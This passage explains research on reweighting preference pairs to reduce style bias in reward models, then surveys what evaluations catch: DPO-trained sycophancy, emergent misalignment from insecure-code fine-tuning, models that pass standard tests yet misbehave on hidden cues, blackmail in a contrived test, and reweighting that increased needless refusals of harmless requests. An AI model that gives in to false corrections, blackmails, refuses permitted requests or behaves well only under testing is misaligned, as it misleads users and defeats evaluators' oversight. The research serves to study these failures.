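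The method first samples many slightly altered copies of the trained model that still fit the training data. For every copy, it records the loss on each training pair and on each benchmark split. If the loss on a pair and the loss on Hard tend to rise and fall together, then giving the pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. The measure of this effect is called a susceptibility:

χ = −Cov(split's loss, pair's loss − average training loss)

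A susceptibility is closely related to an influence function. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) shows that the effect of changing an example's weight, averaged over a set of nearby models, is a covariance, like a susceptibility, so computing it doesn't require inverting the Hessian.

The susceptibilities form a matrix with one row per split and one column per training pair. Wang and colleagues set a target that raises the Easy loss and lowers the other two, in the ratio 2 : −1 : −2. They then use the matrix's pseudo-inverse to find the smallest set of weight changes s that would produce this target if effects simply added up. Each pair's new weight is:

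ρ = 1 + αs

The constant α sets the strength of the change. Retraining multiplies each pair's loss by ρ, so the pair's full weight is ρσ(−m). For the 5.3 percent of pairs with negative ρ, the software swapped the chosen and rejected responses and used the absolute value of ρ.

OffsetBias, one source of training pairs, was built to counter style bias. On average, giving its pairs more weight would raise the loss on Easy chat comparisons and lower it on Hard ones. The target requires both changes, so the method tends to increase the weight of these pairs. The method reduces the weight of another source, Magpie Ultra, because its pairs improve Easy more than Hard, even though they improve most of the splits.

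### What patterning changed

Wang and colleagues retrained the model for one epoch with the new weights. They also tried a finer target with separate goals for chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety prompt. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over five runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
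| Equal | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three-part target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen-part target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With the three-part target, accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 points and accuracy on Easy fell by about as much. The model relied less on style but didn't become a better judge overall. The effect was largest in chat, where accuracy on Hard rose from 29.9 to 65.9 percent. Results on code hardly changed.

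This is the best evidence so far that fixed weights matter in a one-epoch preference run. The changes were moderate, with most weights between about 0.4 and 1.5. Some pairs also had their labels reversed, so this isn't a test of weighting alone, and it doesn't show whether the effect would persist with longer training.

Adding up the weights by group also explained why Easy accuracy on harmless requests that look dangerous fell from 96.3 to 52.2 percent. Wang and colleagues found 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal and the chosen one was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and 27 percent of them had their labels reversed. The method was meant to reduce the preference for length, but it also removed much of the training against needless refusals.

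Resetting those weights to 1 and retraining brought accuracy back to 83.0 percent without reducing the improvement on Hard. This confirms that a group with under 3 percent of the pairs caused most of the drop in accuracy. An evaluation alone would have shown the drop but not which pairs caused it.

Length alone doesn't explain the new weights, since their correlation with the difference in length was only −0.23. In a single run, weights based only on length, on a similar scale, overshot. Hard accuracy was 72.0 percent, Easy accuracy was 46.3 percent, and RewardBench 2 was more than 9 points lower.

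The weights also transferred to other models without new measurements. Hard accuracy rose by 16.0 points on Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 on Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B. Zhang and colleagues found that the sets of useful pairs overlapped more between models in the same family.

The main weakness is that Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the result. RewardBench 2 is more independent, but they consulted it when choosing their settings, and scores on it fell. The changes were also too large to assume that their effects add up, so the theory supports the direction of the new weights but not their size.

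Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 GPU-hours. SteerRM suppresses a reward model's internal formatting features without retraining, and it improved Hard accuracy by up to 13.2 points on a different model. Patterning is therefore a compute-heavy way to remove a style bias, but it doesn't require anyone to identify the bias inside the network first.

### What only an evaluation can catch

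A weight log covers only the training prompts, but training can also change behaviour on other prompts. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published its training data. When the model answered a factual question correctly, they told it that it was wrong. It switched to a wrong answer 12 percent of the time before DPO and 32 percent of the time afterwards.

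Only 11 pairs in the preference data involved a user making a factual correction, and none showed the model giving in to a false one. The behaviour came from differences between the models that wrote the responses. In about half the data, a large Qwen model that often gives in to users wrote the chosen responses, and a small one that rarely does wrote the rejected ones. After training on that half alone, the model gave in to false corrections 35 percent of the time. With all the labels in that half reversed, the rate was 0.6 percent. The initial weights are identical in both cases, although the effects are opposite.

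Changing the weight profile didn't help either. Six other preference objectives, including IPO, KTO and SimPO, produced at least as much of the behaviour as DPO. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses produced less than half of DPO's increase. The contrast between the two writers mattered, not how the objective divided its weight among the pairs.

No small group of pairs caused the behaviour, either. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs that an attribution method linked to it, and the rate hardly changed. Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* describes a different problem on which the same kind of method had worked. DPO had made a model comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, and removing 30,000 pairs eliminated 63 percent of that behaviour. Attribution therefore seems to work better when a limited set of examples causes the problem.

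Filtering has also worked poorly in supervised fine-tuning. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that removing the examples with the highest attribution scores often did worse than removing random ones. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* examines a version of Google's Gemini that had only supervised fine-tuning. It traces two unwanted traits, confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the model that wrote the training answers. The paper analyses where behaviours came from, but it does not give an account of training weights. Outsiders can produce such an account only when developers release the data and checkpoints, which is why Blank and colleagues limited their study to the OLMo and Tülu families.

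Some effects of training may be predictable from the data beforehand. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* forecasts which behaviours DPO will strengthen, and reports that these forecasts explain 90 percent of the variation in what models then learn. Such forecasts still depend on someone choosing which behaviours to look for.

Narrow training can have much broader effects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) builds on the finding that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The paper reports similar effects in other settings, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models. A log would record how much weight each piece of code received, but finding the malicious answers would require testing the model on new prompts.

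*Conditional misalignment* reports that after common remedies, such as mixing in harmless data, models can pass standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt contains cues from the harmful training data. A record of which unusual examples received substantial weight during training would help evaluators choose which cues to test.
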